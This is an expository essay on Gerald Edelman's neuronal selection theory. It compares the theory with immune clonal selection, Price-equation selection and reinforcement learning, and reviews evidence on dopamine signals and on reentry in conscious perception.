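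The researchers would have to detect new synapses very soon after they form. If images were taken a day apart, a synapse could appear and vanish between them, and random growth followed by rapid elimination would look directed. The researchers would also have to change which fibers fire together with the neuron, since surface molecules on the original fibers might attract new synapses. If new synapses then start to form mainly on the newly active fibers, activity is directing the growth. If more synapses form everywhere and only those on the newly active fibers last, activity is selecting among them, as the selectionists claim.

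## Whether neuronal selection is Darwinian: the comparison with the immune system

Even if experience selects among circuits, the process may not be Darwinian, because neuronal groups leave no offspring to inherit what made them successful. Edelman compared his theory with both evolution and the immune system. The immune system is the closer comparison because its selection also happens within one body and one lifetime.

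### How clonal selection works

By the 1950s, the instruction theory of antibodies, in which an antibody folds around the invading molecule, had difficulty explaining some findings. Cziko's *Without Miracles* lists four that the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne thought it could not explain. Antibodies soon outnumber the foreign molecules that supposedly shape them, and they stay in the blood long after those molecules have gone. A second infection brings a faster response than the first. Antibodies made late in a response usually fit the foreign molecule better than early ones.

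In *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955), Jerne proposed that the blood already contains antibodies in a huge variety of shapes. A foreign molecule binds to the ones that happen to fit and carries them to cells that can make more of them. Soderqvist (1994), in *Darwinian Overtones*, describes the mixed reception. By Jerne's account, James Watson answered, "It stinks." Jerne's theory required cells to copy a protein, which molecular biologists were coming to believe cells can't do. Burnet found the idea "so attractive, though obviously wrong", and in 1957 he removed the difficulty by proposing that whole cells multiply instead. David Talmage also suggested that year that cells are selected, and within about a decade most immunologists agreed.

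In its modern form, clonal selection has six steps:

1. Before any infection, the body produces a varied stock of white blood cells called B cells. Each developing cell joins fragments of its antibody genes in a random combination and adds random bits of DNA. It then carries one kind of antibody on its surface. Together the cells can make more than 100 million kinds.
2. Immature cells that bind the body's own molecules die.
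3. A foreign molecule enters the body, and the few cells whose antibodies fit it bind to it.
4. These cells divide repeatedly. Some of their descendants release large amounts of antibody.
5. The antibody genes mutate rapidly as the cells divide. Cells that now bind better are more likely to keep dividing, so later antibodies fit better than early ones.
6. Some of the selected cells survive the infection. They form the immune system's memory and speed up the next response.

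Edelman found that antibodies consist of separate chains of amino acids. In 1961 he and his colleagues reported structural differences between antibodies with different targets, and in 1969 his group published the complete sequence of one antibody. *Immunology (1955-1975)* explains that antibodies have constant and variable regions, which suggested that their variety came from DNA. This mattered because a genetic origin fits selection better than it fits Pauling's theory, in which the same chain could fold into many shapes.

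Before Edelman's work on antibodies appeared, Jerne and Burnet had both published theories that the immune system works by selection. Some popular accounts credit Edelman with discovering this, and Seth's obituary comes close to doing so, but Soderqvist rejects the claim.

### From antibodies to learning

Jerne also saw a similarity between making antibodies and learning. In a 1966 essay that Soderqvist quotes, he took up a puzzle from Socrates. People can't search for what they already know or for what they don't know, because in that case they wouldn't know what to look for. Socrates concluded that learning is recollection. Jerne thought the same reasoning applied to antibodies, since the body can't learn from a foreign molecule how to make an antibody that it lacks the capacity to make.

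In a 1967 chapter, "Antibodies and Learning", Jerne asked whether the brain might learn by selection too. His argument was that biologists had repeatedly started with an instructive explanation of something that resembled learning and later replaced it with a selective one. This is a good reason to look for selection in the brain, but a few cases can't establish that it is there.

The two systems are large enough to compare, but the comparison depends on what counts as a variant. In his 1984 Nobel lecture, Jerne estimated that a human has about a trillion lymphocytes, the class of white blood cells that includes B cells. This is at least ten times the number of neurons. By Edelman's estimate, the cortex has a thousand times as many connections as the body has lymphocytes. But if the variants are separate groups of 1,000 neurons, the cortex has only about 30 million.

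| | Evolution | Immune system | Brain, in Edelman's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mutation and reshuffling of genes | Random joining of gene fragments, then mutation | Irregular growth, cell death and changes in synapses |
| Unit | Usually the organism or the gene | The B cell | The neuronal group |
| Test of fitness | Survival and reproduction | Binding a foreign molecule | Responding to a signal, with results that the value systems favor |
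| Copying | Offspring | Cell division | None; synapses grow stronger |
| Inheritance | Offspring receive genes, with some errors | Daughter cells receive antibody genes, with many errors | None; the same group keeps its changed synapses |

The most important difference is that neuronal groups are not copied. A group that becomes twice as strong is still one group. A B cell that divides ten times leaves about 1,000 descendants, and each can mutate separately, so the few cells with better antibodies can take over even if nearly all the mutations are harmful.

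### The criticisms and Michod's reply

Crick told an audience in San Diego that the good ideas in Edelman's 1987 book shouldn't mislead anyone into thinking the whole book was good, according to The Scientist's *University Briefs*. He gave more detailed reasons for his criticism in his 1989 article, "Neural Edelmanism".

*Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) quotes Crick's objections to Edelman's theory. Crick accepted that strengthening a set of connections could correspond to the multiplication of immune cells. But he thought a theory of selection among synapses would cover "almost all theories of neural nets", so it would hardly be new. Selection among groups would be new, but Crick doubted that Edelman had shown it. In Edelman's simulation of the touch cortex, a confused mass of connections turned into fairly distinct groups.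 Crick suggested calling this "group formation", since selection among groups requires groups that already exist.

This is a strong objection to that simulation. Fernando and colleagues partly concede it but point out that selection could begin once the groups had formed.

According to Patton and Parisi, Horace Barlow asked in his 1988 *Nature* review whether the book marked a new era or was a hopeless muddle. He also asked what an animal gains when more cells take up a job that others already do. This question is easy to answer for the immune system, where more cells release more antibody, but harder for the brain.

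The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod reviewed the book in 1989 and thought the analogy with natural selection was sound. In evolution, differences between organisms lead to differences in reproduction, and inheritance turns these into changes in the population. In the brain, differences between neuronal groups lead to different responses to a stimulus, and the rules of synaptic change make some of those responses more likely in future. A group's probability of responding corresponds to an organism's number of offspring.

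Edelman cited Michod in his 1993 reply to Crick, Barlow and Purves. He accepted that natural selection works through differential reproduction, while selection by experience works through the "differential amplification" of populations of synapses, but he regarded both as selection.

Michod and Edelman are right that selection doesn't always require reproduction. The immune system selects when it kills immature cells that bind the body's own molecules, even if the surviving cells never divide. But "Darwinian" usually means more than selection. The biologist John Maynard Smith required a unit of evolution to multiply and to pass on its characteristics with occasional variation. A fire multiplies but doesn't meet this definition, because a new fire doesn't inherit the peculiarities of the old one. Fernando and colleagues conclude that Edelman's theory is selectionist but not Darwinian by this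 definition.

### Four circuits and the Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that helps to separate the two ideas. According to *Price's equation made clear*, he first applied it to natural selection on genes and later extended it to all forms of evolutionary change. For a population of circuits, it is

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is a trait of circuit i, such as how often it succeeds. The circuit's fitness, wᵢ, is the factor by which its share of the activity grows or shrinks. Bars mark averages, and Δ marks a change. The covariance, cov, is positive when circuits with higher trait values tend to have higher fitness. The last term is the average effect of changes within the circuits.

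Suppose a monkey has four circuits, each producing a different way of opening a nut. At first it uses each on a quarter of its attempts. Success strengthens a circuit, so the circuit's fitness is proportional to its success rate.

| Circuit | Success rate | Share of attempts before | Fitness | Share of attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 25% | 0.4 | 10% |
| B | 40% | 25% | 0.8 | 20% |
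| C | 60% | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
| D | 80% | 25% | 1.6 | 40% |

The monkey's average success rate rises from 50 to 60 percent. The covariance accounts for the whole increase. Multiplying each circuit's difference from the average fitness by its difference from the average success rate gives 18, 2, 2 and 18, which have a mean of 10. The last term is zero because no circuit has changed.

If the same rule still applies, the average rises to about 67 percent after the second round, 71 percent after the third and 79 percent after the tenth. It can never pass 80 percent, because D is the best circuit available and strengthening it doesn't create a better one.

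The last term covers changes within Edelman's circuits. Suppose a random change in D's synapses raises its success rate to 85 percent. The monkey now has a better circuit than any it started with. But if the change lowers the rate to 70 percent, the old version of D is lost unless the brain can restore it. With copying, the brain could keep D and try out the change in a copy. Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry (2008), in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, consider this the main advantage of copying. They compare Edelman's and Changeux's models to a population of hill-climbers, each improving by small steps from wherever it happens to start.

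The equation supports Michod's claim that neuronal groups can undergo selection, but it is so general that this doesn't prove much. Price told a friend that it applies equally well to choosing a radio station by turning a dial. Fernando and colleagues add that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, fits this general picture of selection. The equation also describes only one step at a time. To work out the second round in the example, one needs to know each circuit's new share and how that share will change next, and a theory of the brain has to supply those details.

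### Could neural patterns be copied?

Copying matters most when there are too many possibilities to try them all. A protein 100 amino acids long has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Fernando and colleagues report that a pool of random RNA needs at least 10 billion molecules for an even chance of containing one that binds a particular amino acid. In simulations, 10,000 molecules that mutate and multiply for about 100 generations are typically enough to find a target. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it illustrates how much a search can gain by building on partial successes.

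Fernando and colleagues suspected that some human thinking poses similar problems, and doubted that random trial and error guided by reward could be enough to learn a language. That doesn't make copying necessary, because language models learn grammar by gradient descent, which has no built-in step that copies successful circuits. But gradient descent also calculates how to adjust each connection, which random trial and error does not.

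The 2008 paper presented a model of how a brain might copy a small circuit. It used two layers of simulated neurons, a parent layer and an offspring layer:

1. Each parent neuron had a strong connection to one partner in the offspring layer.
2. Random stimulation made the parent neurons fire, and their partners fired in a similar order.
3. In the offspring layer, a connection grew stronger if the neuron sending signals along it regularly fired just before the one receiving them. The offspring layer could therefore acquire the parent's connections.

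After 1,000 seconds of simulated time, the offspring layer had copied a pattern of connections in a chain of 50 neurons without error. But the method failed on some circuits of only three neurons. If A excites B and B excites C, A regularly fires before C, so the copy may gain a direct connection from A to C that the original lacks. The researchers added mechanisms to correct such errors, and could then evolve networks of 20 to 30 neurons toward a chosen pattern.

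The model is a useful demonstration, but it assumes a lot. When the researchers simulated how the connections between the layers might form, some ended up in the wrong place, so they assumed perfect connections in the later experiments. They also chose the target pattern themselves.

Later models mostly copy patterns of activity, which can change much faster than wiring. In *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, a population of networks stores patterns and recalls them imperfectly. The best recalled pattern then goes back to the networks, with small errors, as input and as a new pattern to learn. When the networks could only recall stored patterns, the system needed a suitable series of them to reach the best solution. With continued learning, it could reach a solution that no network had stored at the start.

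In *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2021) used networks that trained their neighbors. The network with the better output became the teacher, and the other learned to reproduce that output with slight variations. The system improved its solutions to problems such as finding a short route through many cities. But above a certain level of noise, it lost its gains faster than selection could preserve them. A real brain is noisy, so any copying in it would have to be accurate enough to stay below that level.

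The proposal remains possible, but none of these models establishes that brains copy anything. In 2012 Fernando and colleagues called the evidence circumstantial. Their best example was a finding that one neuron can acquire another's response characteristics, which they described as a minimal case of copying. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* acknowledged in 2015 that the hypothesis had no experimental verification. In 2021 Czégel and colleagues still did not know which neural processes would correspond to copying, inheritance and selection.

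Edelman also recognized that his theory was less settled than the one about antibodies. In a 2005 interview for Web of Stories, he said he couldn't look back on his neuronal theory with the same satisfaction.

### What depends on the name

Much of Edelman's theory doesn't depend on whether "Darwinian" is the right word. Experience could strengthen some neuronal groups over others, and reentry could link them, without any group being copied. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, argues that selection within a brain can give a structure its function. This would explain how circuits for reading can have a function even though writing is too recent for evolution to have produced them. His argument seems to require that neural structures be selected, but not that they reproduce.

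Calling neuronal selection Darwinian matters when people use the name to explain creativity. Natural selection can produce an eye because each generation builds on the successes of earlier ones. If a brain only strengthens existing circuits, the evolution of the eye is no reason to expect the brain to produce new solutions. Edelman would then need another explanation of where better variants come from. Spontaneous activity, further growth and small changes in synapses are all plausible sources, but none is specifically Darwinian.

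### What would show that brains copy circuits

Two parts of a brain could show the same pattern without one having copied it from the other. Both might have learned it from the same experience, or one might only be relaying the other's signals. Researchers could reduce the first problem by using light to train a patch of cortex to produce an arbitrary sequence, such as four groups of neurons firing in the order 3-1-4-2. They would then look for the sequence in a second, untrained patch and check whether it continued there after they silenced the first.

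They would also have to test whether variations are heritable. If they changed the second patch's sequence to 3-1-2-4, a third patch that learned from it should acquire the changed order and keep it. This would be good evidence of copying with inheritance. To show natural selection as well, they would have to reward the animal when one version of the sequence occurred and find that this version spread to more patches than the other. If both versions spread equally well whatever the reward, the brain would contain replicators but show no sign that selection was acting on them.

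## Whether value systems differ from reward in reinforcement learning

The immune system selects cells that bind a foreign molecule, but a brain needs a different test for which circuits to strengthen. In Edelman's theory, value systems provide this test by signaling which events matter to the animal. Reward plays much the same role in reinforcement learning. If value and reward are the same thing, part of Edelman's theory describes a kind of learning that computers already do.

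### How a value signal changes synapses

Edelman compared the value systems in his robots to the brain's neuromodulatory systems. These are fairly small sets of neurons whose axons spread through much of the brain and release chemicals, such as dopamine, that affect how readily synapses change. Such a signal reaches many synapses at once, so it can't specify a separate change for each. It mainly affects synapses that have just been active.

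Darwin III, a simulated creature with one eye and one arm, had a built-in value that Edelman phrased as "seeing is better than not seeing". When an object strongly stimulated the center of the retina, recently active synapses grew stronger. In Edelman and Reeke's patented automaton, this value affected the connections between a visual map and the cells that moved the eye left, right, up or down. The value system did not specify which movement would bring an object on the left into the center.

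Darwin III couldn't learn consistent behavior without its value networks, but a reinforcement learning program would fail in the same way without its reward, because it would have no information about which actions had worked.

A simplified version of Darwin III's rule is

Δw = η × pre × post × value

where Δw is the change in a synapse's strength, pre and post are the activity of the sending and receiving cells, and η sets the speed of learning. Older rules, based on the ideas of the psychologist Donald Hebb, use only the activity of the two cells. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, review rules that add a neuromodulatory signal as a third factor.

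Suppose an object appears to the left of Darwin III's gaze. A visual cell for that position has an activity of 0.8. The cell that moves the eye left happens to reach 0.5, and the one that moves it right reaches only 0.1. The eye moves left, the object lands in the center of the retina, and the value signal is 1. If the learning rate η is 0.1, the connection to the "left" cell grows by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1, which is 0.04, and the connection to the "right" cell grows by 0.008. The next object on the left will be slightly more likely to make the eye move left. If the eye had missed, the value signal would have been 0 and neither connection would have changed.

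The value signal arrives after the eye has moved, so learning requires some trace of the synapses' earlier activity. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, a 2018 review, discusses the experimental evidence for such traces. In 2014, for example, Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine enlarged the spines on certain neurons in slices of mouse brain only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the spines received input. The value signal in Darwin VII, the robot that learned which blocks tasted good, was similarly drawn out, rising and falling over nine steps of the simulation, or nearly two seconds.

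### The temporal-difference error

A reinforcement learning program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behavior to get more reward in the long run. Learning is hard when the reward comes late. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later, when it is unclear which turn was the mistake.

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, deals with this by comparing each prediction with the next one. The temporal-difference error is

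δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and V is the total future reward the program predicts from a given situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Computer scientists call V "value", but Edelman's built-in value is closer to r.

Darwin III's eye movement can also illustrate this rule. In this example, γ is 1, and each trial ends with a reward of 1 when the object lands in the center of the retina. The prediction starts at 0, so the first success gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0, or 1. If the prediction moves by a tenth of each error, it reaches about 0.9 after 22 successes. The table uses the error in place of value in the three-factor rule and holds the activity of the two cells constant.

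| Event | Value signal | Change in synapse | Temporal-difference error | Change in synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 1 | +0.04 | 1 | +0.04 |
| Success when the prediction is 0.9 | 1 | +0.04 | 0.1 | +0.004 |
| Miss when the prediction is 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.036 |
| Object appears, raising the prediction from 0 to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.036 |

The rules change the synapse in the same way after the first success. After that, the temporal-difference rule changes it little when outcomes match the prediction and weakens it when they are worse. The temporal-difference rule also strengthens synapses that were active just before a rise in predicted reward, even if no reward has arrived yet.

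Experiments on "blocking" favor a rule based on prediction errors. If food always follows a light, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If a sound then accompanies the light and food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Under the simple value rule, the sound should gain strength because it was present just before the food, but under the temporal-difference rule it should not, because the light already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from.

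However, Edelman's models were less crude than the simple rule suggests. In the patent, Edelman and Reeke calculate value from the change in a chosen measure since the previous step. For reaching, one measure they suggest is the distance between the hand and the object, so the signal can reflect progress toward the object as well as arrival. This resembles the part of the temporal-difference error that subtracts one prediction from the next. The main difference is that the designers supplied the measure of progress, whereas a temporal-difference program learns its predictions.

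### How neutral cues acquire value

Edelman's group soon made value learnable too. Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994), in *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, simulated a nervous system that learned to turn its eye toward a visual stimulus. They then allowed the connections leading into the value system to change by the same rule as the others. A cue that regularly came before something valuable could then acquire value by activating the value system.

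Friston and colleagues tested this with second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about one cue from another cue rather than directly from a reward. For instance, a dog that knows a bell means food can learn that a light means the bell. Their model learned to distinguish sounds without direct positive reinforcement, even when the sounds brought slight negative reinforcement. As it learned, the value system's responses shifted from one sense to another. Acquired value therefore serves much the same function as the prediction V in reinforcement learning, and the paper discusses how the two approaches are related.

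Darwin X, a later robot from Edelman's institute, used a temporal-difference rule. It searched a room for a circle of black paper that its camera couldn't pick out but its infrared sensor could detect at close range. When the robot reached the circle, the learning signal was the reward minus the value system's activity one cycle earlier. Hitting a wall made the signal negative. At other times, the signal was the change in the value system's activity over the last cycle. The researchers trained nine versions of the robot, and the median search time fell from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 seconds in the last four.

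Edelman still called this a value system, so it is hard to argue that value and reward must be different kinds of mechanism, at least in his robots.

### What dopamine neurons signal

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected these ideas to recordings from monkeys. In one task, a monkey saw a small light, touched a lever and received a drop of juice. Before training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice would have come.

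The temporal-difference error matches the neurons' responses. It is positive when the juice is a surprise, close to zero when the light has predicted it, and negative when the predicted juice fails to arrive. The drop in firing when the juice fails to arrive is the most informative result, because the neurons had no stimulus to respond to at that moment, so the brain must have kept track of when the juice was due.

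Schultz and colleagues cited Friston's model as a similar interpretation of neuromodulators. Dopamine neurons fit Edelman's description of a value system well. They respond to things that matter to the animal, their axons spread widely, and dopamine affects synaptic change. In the recordings, the signal also depends on what the animal expects, which Darwin III's original value rule did not include. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) still describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward prediction error signal, alongside more specific signals elsewhere in the brain.

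Since 2022, researchers have disputed this interpretation. Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals look back from a reward for its likely cause, and that dopamine signals which events are worth learning about in this way. In one test, they gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to the drops grew with experience, which a simple prediction-error account gives no reason to expect.

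Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) tracked the movements of mice learning that a cue came before a reward, and altered the mice's dopamine activity by realistic amounts. A model in which dopamine sets how fast the mouse learns from its actions explained the results better than the standard model, in which dopamine carries the prediction error. The first model is closer to Edelman's original idea, since a signal that sets the speed of learning doesn't also have to indicate whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted.

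Qian, Uchida and colleagues (2025) defended temporal-difference learning. They trained mice to expect a reward after an odor, then gave extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original odor, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different odor came before the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The model of Jeong and colleagues did not predict this difference. A temporal-difference model did, if it represented the time between trials suitably.

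In 2026 Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues reported that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. Over a fixed period, the researchers could remove up to 19 of every 20 pairings of cue and reward without affecting how much the mice learned overall. This is hard to explain with a fixed learning rate, and the researchers explained it with their backward-looking account.

The evidence so far has probably not refuted temporal-difference learning, partly because its supporters can adjust how the model represents time. Such adjustments are reasonable, since nobody knows how the brain represents time, but they make the theory harder to refute. Edelman's theory depends less on the outcome, because it requires only a widespread signal that reflects what matters to the animal and influences synaptic change. Each of these accounts of dopamine would meet that requirement, so the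 dopamine evidence supports his theory only weakly.

### Who sets the values, and how many there are

Edelman stressed that Darwin III's learning did not depend on "any measure of error supplied by an external observer". This distinguishes it from supervised learning, in which a trainer supplies the correct answers, but not from reinforcement learning, in which the program calculates its own temporal-difference error and the reward doesn't indicate which action would have been right.

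The origin of a value or reward doesn't change how the learning works. Evolution gave animals their values, whereas rewards in engineered systems come from what Schultz and colleagues call "design goals". Edelman's team chose Darwin III's values, and the same values would have produced the same learning if they had evolved. Researchers have also used simulated evolution to find good reward signals for learning programs. A value's origin might still affect what an animal's brain states mean, if their meaning depends on their history.

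The number of signals could be a more important difference. Krichmar, who worked with Edelman, says Edelman thought value could signal hunger, fear and reward, among other things. Krichmar and Hwu associate different neuromodulators with different kinds of value, linking dopamine to reward, serotonin to avoiding harm, noradrenaline to unexpected events and acetylcholine to attention. A robot called CARL approached green panels, which activated its simulated dopamine system, and fled from red panels, which activated its simulated serotonin system.

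Most reinforcement learning programs combine everything into one reward. Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal with only one such signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. But programs can also use several rewards, and an animal that is both hungry and afraid still has to choose which to act on. Having several values therefore seems to be a design choice rather than a fundamental difference from reinforcement learning.

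### A bias on learning or a quantity to maximize

Biasing which synapses change and maximizing reward can be two descriptions of the same process, although defenders of Edelman could say that value only biases synaptic change, whereas a reinforcement learning program is designed to maximize its reward. In 1992 Ronald Williams showed that certain simple learning rules, which multiply reward by a measure of recent activity, increase expected reward on average without calculating which direction of change would do so. Some three-factor rules are of this type, so a system can maximize reward even though each synapse responds only to local activity and a widespread signal.

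Darwin VII is a better example of a real difference between value and reward. Both good and bad tastes activated the robot's value system, so its signal marked an event as important but not as good or bad. When a block tasted bad and the robot backed away by reflex, the value signal strengthened the connections between cells that responded to the block's appearance and cells active during the reflex.

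Darwin VII learned to avoid bad-tasting blocks because its value signal controlled how much it learned, while its reflexes determined what it learned to do. If it had been maximizing the value signal, it should have sought out bad-tasting blocks as well as good ones. In a standard reinforcement learning program, a bad taste would produce a negative reward and make the action that led to it less likely.

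Even this difference isn't consistent across Edelman's robots, since hitting a wall gave Darwin X a negative signal that weakened synapses. "Value" in his work covers both signals that control how much is learned and signals that indicate whether the result was good, and only the second kind is much like reward.

### Needs, curiosity and a body at risk

In animals, the value of a thing depends on the state of the body. Water is worth more to a thirsty dog than to one that has just drunk. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) built this into reinforcement learning by defining reward as a reduction in the distance between the body's current state and its ideal state. Suppose an animal should have 100 units of water and has 70. Drinking 20 units reduces the shortage from 30 to 10, so the reward is 20. If it already has 95, the same drink takes it from 5 units short to 15 units over, so the reward is −10.

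Edelman and Reeke's patent had already included something similar. Besides values that depend on the surroundings, it describes internal values based on the activity of another part of the simulated nervous system. Such a value could rise until a certain number of cells were active and fall if more became active, which would help keep that activity near a set level.

Curiosity is another intermediate case. Krichmar and Hwu describe a robot dog that Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues built to seek out situations where it could learn. The robot started with easy situations, moved on to harder ones and avoided those where it could learn nothing. The reward came from its own learning progress, and nobody had to specify which objects were worth handling. The designers still decided that learning should be rewarding, much as evolution may have done for young animals.

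Neither case puts a living body at stake. Krichmar and Hwu consider this an unsolved problem, because pain, hunger, thirst and fatigue drive an animal's values, while a robot's values have no such connection to its body. They suggest tying a robot's hunger to its battery level. A robot that ignored this signal would stop moving, but someone could recharge it, whereas an animal that ignores its hunger for long enough dies.

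The risk of death explains why animals have the values they do, but it doesn't have to appear in the learning rule. A simulated animal with a simulated water supply could learn to drink in exactly the same way as a real one. If a living body makes a difference, it more likely affects whether thirst feels like anything than how the animal learns to find water.

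## Whether experience depends on reentry: evidence from perception, anesthesia and animals

In Edelman's theory, thirst feels like something because reentry connects the brain activity behind it with the rest of a conscious scene. The evidence bears on three claims: that reentry accompanies experience, that experience needs it, and that it is enough for experience. Recordings of brain activity can support the first claim. Researchers have to interfere with reentry to test the second. The third is false if reentry occurs in an unconscious brain. The standard term "neural correlates of consciousness" blurs the differences between these claims, because Tononi and Koch (2008) define it as the minimal neuronal mechanisms that together suffice for a particular conscious percept, which is more than a correlation.

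### Rivalry between the eyes

In binocular rivalry, each eye looks at a different picture. The person mostly sees one picture at a time, and every few seconds the other takes over, although neither picture has changed. Researchers can therefore look for brain activity that changes with the experience.

Edelman's group published two such studies, one led by Tononi in 1998 and one by Ramesh Srinivasan in 1999. Volunteers saw red vertical stripes with one eye and blue horizontal stripes with the other, and each picture flickered at its own steady rate. Neurons that respond to a flickering picture produce a signal at the same rate, so if the red stripes flicker seven times a second, a signal at that rate probably comes from neurons responding to them.

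When people saw a picture, the signal at its flicker rate usually grew stronger at several of the 148 magnetic sensors around the head, including some over the frontal cortex. Signals from distant sensors also became much more coherent, meaning their relative timing was steadier, both within a hemisphere and between the two. This would be expected if, as Edelman's theory holds, reentry ties distant areas together during experience.

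But magnetic fields spread, so two distant sensors can pick up the same source. When other researchers later repeated the measurements and analyzed the timing of the signals more closely, they found that a few sources in the visual cortex, at the back of the head, could explain activity across the whole array. The coherence between distant sensors in the earlier studies may therefore have come from the visual cortex alone.

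Researchers who estimated the sources of the signals have found somewhat wider activity. Cosmelli, David and colleagues (2004), in *Waves of consciousness*, traced part of the tagged response to parietal and frontal areas. Bock, Fesi and colleagues (2019), in *Tagged MEG measures binocular rivalry in a cortical network*, tested ten people and found that signals in both the primary visual cortex (V1) and later visual areas rose and fell with what they perceived. Single-neuron recordings in monkeys, which avoid the problem of spreading fields, also indicate that later areas follow experience more closely. According to *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning*, most neurons in a late area for recognizing objects follow what the monkey reports seeing, but far fewer do in V1, and researchers have detected none in the part of the thalamus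 that relays signals from the eyes.

These results show where activity changes with experience but not whether signals run both ways. In *Alpha oscillations mediate inhibitory control and perceptual transitions during binocular rivalry*, Mokri, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this. They recorded brain activity in 28 people viewing non-flickering red and green stripes, and estimated the direction of influence from how well activity in one area predicted later activity in another. Before one image became dominant, the influence of parietal areas on early visual areas increased. After the switch, the balance shifted toward signals running forward.

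This fits reentry well, but the timing is less certain than it looks because Mokri and colleagues measured it from button presses. People need a moment to press, so activity before the press could still follow the change in experience. When the same people watched pictures that really did change, a slow rhythm in V1 began to weaken about 430 milliseconds before the press, compared with about 780 milliseconds during rivalry. The difference suggests that some of the activity came before the switch. A third area that influenced both of the others could also make one seem to drive the other.

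A more basic limit of rivalry as a test of Edelman's theory is that the person is conscious throughout. The experiments can therefore show what accompanies seeing red instead of green, but not what distinguishes having an experience from having none.

### Interfering with returning signals

The best-known attempt to interfere with returning signals used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disturbs the cortex beneath it. A pulse over V5, a visual area that responds to motion, can make a person see a moving flash. In 2001 Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh followed it with a pulse over V1. If the second pulse came roughly 10 to 40 milliseconds after the first, people often saw no flash, or one that did not move. The flash started in V5, not in the eyes, so it seems to have depended on a signal traveling back from V5 to V1.

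The second pulse may instead have reached areas next to V1, or added so much noise that people missed a faint flash. V1 might also support V5 in some general way without receiving a specific signal from it. In 2007 Juha Silvanto and colleagues stimulated V5 on both sides of the brain in a man who had lost V1 in one hemisphere, and he saw flashes in the blind half of his visual field. Seeing a flash therefore doesn't always require signals to return to V1 in the same hemisphere. But V5 exchanges signals with many other areas, so the flashes he saw may still have depended on reentry elsewhere.

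Masking interferes with returning signals less directly. A picture appears for a few hundredths of a second, and a second pattern, the mask, follows so quickly that people don't notice the picture. The proposed explanation is that signals from the picture travel forward through the visual areas, but by the time later areas send signals back, the early areas are already processing the mask. In 2007 Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme recorded brain activity while people looked for a textured square. With a mask, the early response to the square remained, but the later response, which the researchers attributed to reentry, disappeared, and people could no longer detect the square.

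Not seeing the square could cause the loss of the response, since people pay attention to what they see and remember it. The mask may also weaken the forward signal. Stephen Macknik and Susana Martinez-Conde have argued that inhibition between neurons along the forward path can explain masking without returning signals.

In animals, researchers can silence the returning fibers directly. In 2015, Manita and colleagues used light to silence fibers running from a motor area back to the touch cortex of mice, and the mice became worse at distinguishing textures. Of these experiments, this one shows most clearly what the fibers do, but it is the weakest test of experience because a mouse might perform badly while still feeling the floor. Good performance doesn't guarantee awareness either, since some people with damage to V1 can point to objects they say they can't see.

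Together, the experiments make it likely that returning signals contribute to normal perception. They don't establish that experience is impossible without those signals, because each experiment interfered with one path and left most of the brain's other loops intact.

### Anesthesia and deep sleep

Anesthesia removes experience as a whole, so it avoids the main limit of the rivalry studies. Edelman and Gally drew on research with propofol, a common anesthetic that produces slow waves of electrical activity that rise and fall together across much of the brain. Areas that all follow one rhythm can't do different things at once. If consciousness consists of making fine discriminations, as Edelman thought, it should fade when the areas lose their independence.

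Perez Velazquez, Mateos and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon*, illustrate the idea by counting patterns of connection. A brain with four networks has six pairs of networks, and a pair counts as connected when the two networks' activity is correlated. If exactly one pair is connected, there are six possible patterns. If three pairs are connected, there are 20, and if all six are connected, there is only one. The number of possible patterns therefore rises with synchrony up to a point and then falls.

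Edelman and Gally write that reentry between the thalamus and the cortex produces the slow waves, so by their own account reentry continues while the patient is unconscious. This counts against the claim that reentry is enough for experience. Edelman could accept that it is not enough, because his theory also requires signals that vary and a loop through value-category memory. But it means that a brain scan showing two-way signals is not by itself evidence of experience.

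Research on complexity supports the idea that varied brain activity matters for experience. In one method, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the response. In a waking person, the pulse sets off a varied chain of activity in different areas. In dreamless sleep, the response is usually simple and either stays near the coil or spreads as one uniform wave. Researchers measure the variety by compressing the recording on a computer, because a varied response compresses less.

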